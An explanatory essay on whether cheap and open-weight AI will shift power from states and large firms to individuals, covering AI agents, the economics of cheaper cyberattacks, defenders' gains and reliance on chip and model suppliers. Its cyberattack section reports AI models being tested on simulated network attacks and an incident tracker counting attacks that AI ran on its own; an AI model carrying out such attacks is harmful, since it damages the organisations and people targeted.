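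A lead in AI matters in contests, where the other side is improving too. Two companies in a lawsuit may both get much better legal work, but only one can win. The same applies to trading, war, and attacks on a network that has competent defenders. The claim that AI will strengthen individuals is mostly about how much they can do, and is already true for many people. Whether AI will weaken states depends mostly on how their abilities compare with those of others. Cheap AI is therefore weak evidence that states will lose power while governments can buy the leading models, although they may be slow to use them.

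The leading companies also benefit from falling prices. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, gave this as a reason why open models threaten those companies less than they appear to. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A lead of a few months is most valuable in the case Segal fears, where it helps the leading company build the next model faster.

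### Agents that do a professional's work

An AI agent carries out tasks with many steps instead of just answering questions. If agents could replace lawyers, accountants and programmers, one person could do what now takes a firm. Hammond expected three people to be able to build a company worth billions by 2032 to 2035. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models.

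The quality of AI agents' work is still uneven. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the group gave six models, including the two that top its index, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. This is one group's test, and its standard may be demanding, but the result suggests that benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether an agent can replace a professional. An expert still has to check the work, so agents help experts more than beginners.

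Better agents would not necessarily make people more equal. Suppose an hour of an agent's work costs $1. A person with $100 can buy 100 hours, and a company with $10 million can buy 10 million. If the price falls 13-fold, the person gets 1,300 hours and the company 130 million, so the company still has 100,000 times as many. The extra hours help the person a great deal if 1,300 is enough to start a business or fight an eviction, but much less in a dispute with the company.

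AI agents could also weaken governments by overloading them. Hammond expects courts to be overwhelmed by AI-assisted lawsuits, and the American tax authority to audit an ever smaller share of returns. But agencies can use agents too, and people cannot use a clever tax return to hide wages that their employers report. The risk of overload is greatest where the law lets citizens automate their part of a procedure but requires officials to do theirs by hand.

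### Attacks by small groups

Among the mechanisms by which AI might disperse power, the evidence has recently changed most for cheap attacks. In April 2026 two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing, and open-weight models a few months behind the leaders are cheaper to run. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that got about as far. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these tests may overstate what the models could do against a well-protected target. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI both encourage organisations to invest in basic security and to use AI in their defences.

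*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, lists 80 reported attacks in 2025 in which AI use was stated or suspected, and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. The tracker counts published reports, so some of the increase reflects more attention to the subject. People were still in charge of most of the 289 attacks since 2023, and AI ran 25 on its own. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, compared polls from June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced cyber incidents, though three months is a short time to see a change.

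Attacks can become more common without becoming more sophisticated if they become cheaper. Suppose an attempt costs $1,000 and a success brings in $10,000. Attempts are profitable only if more than 10 per cent succeed, so a target on which 5 per cent succeed is not worth attacking. If the cost falls 13-fold, to $77, the threshold falls to 0.77 per cent and the same target becomes worth attacking. Ordinary precautions that cut the success rate to 0.5 per cent would make it unprofitable again, but only until the cost falls below $50. Crime also takes people's time, and the proceeds are difficult to launder, so its cost will fall more slowly than the price of AI.

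Defenders have also gained from AI. Notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious software flaws in June 2026, about 3.5 times the previous monthly record (Emberson, *Disclosed CVEs*, 2026). The increase followed Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic let selected organisations use a powerful model to find weaknesses. But a fix protects users only once they install it, and Epoch AI reported in October that AI could turn some published fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

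Whether publishing weights helps defenders or attackers more therefore depends partly on how fast each side can adapt. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, argues that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. His company used an open-weight model to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos, a critic, replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both can be right, because a company full of engineers can keep up with attackers even if a hospital with old software cannot. AISI sees the months before open models catch up as time for such hospitals and similar organisations to prepare.

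Small groups are gaining ability, but that does not mean states are losing power. Cheap drones gave the Houthis a way to close a sea route, and AI may let small gangs harass companies on a similar scale, but neither gives the attackers the means to govern. Frightened people may also ask their governments for more protection. Hammond himself cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, which 19 men carried out and which led to years of wider surveillance.

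### Who supplies the open models

The most serious objection to hopes for open-weight models is that their users depend on a few large organisations. Very few companies can make advanced chips. The largest models do not fit on a home computer, so most people who run them rent machines from cloud companies, and governments can give those companies orders. Users also depend on whoever pays for training, and any sponsor can stop publishing. Most of the leading open-weight models now come from a handful of Chinese firms, including Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Meta released the weights of its Llama models for years, but Epoch AI's data list Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through the company. Alibaba, which has published many of its models, kept Qwen 3.6 Plus closed.

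Governments have more control over chips than over other parts of AI. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, built with Chinese chips, had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. China is also more exposed than the United States to disruptions in chip supply. Buterin's proposed weekly approvals would work only because so few companies make this hardware, and dependence on those companies worries other advocates of decentralisation.

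Defenders of open models have good replies. A sponsor that stops publishing cannot take back the models it has already released, and if one cloud company refuses to host a model, another in a different country may accept it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. Followers also seem to need less compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5, and it came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index less than six months later. Trade data also suggest that smugglers evaded export controls by moving about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

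These replies work better for what people can do with AI than for how they compare with their rivals. If every sponsor stopped publishing models, a clinic could keep using its copy of a good medical model for years, and no government could easily prevent it. But a company or a rebel army that needed to match a rival would fall behind within months and have to go back to whoever owned the newest models and the chips.
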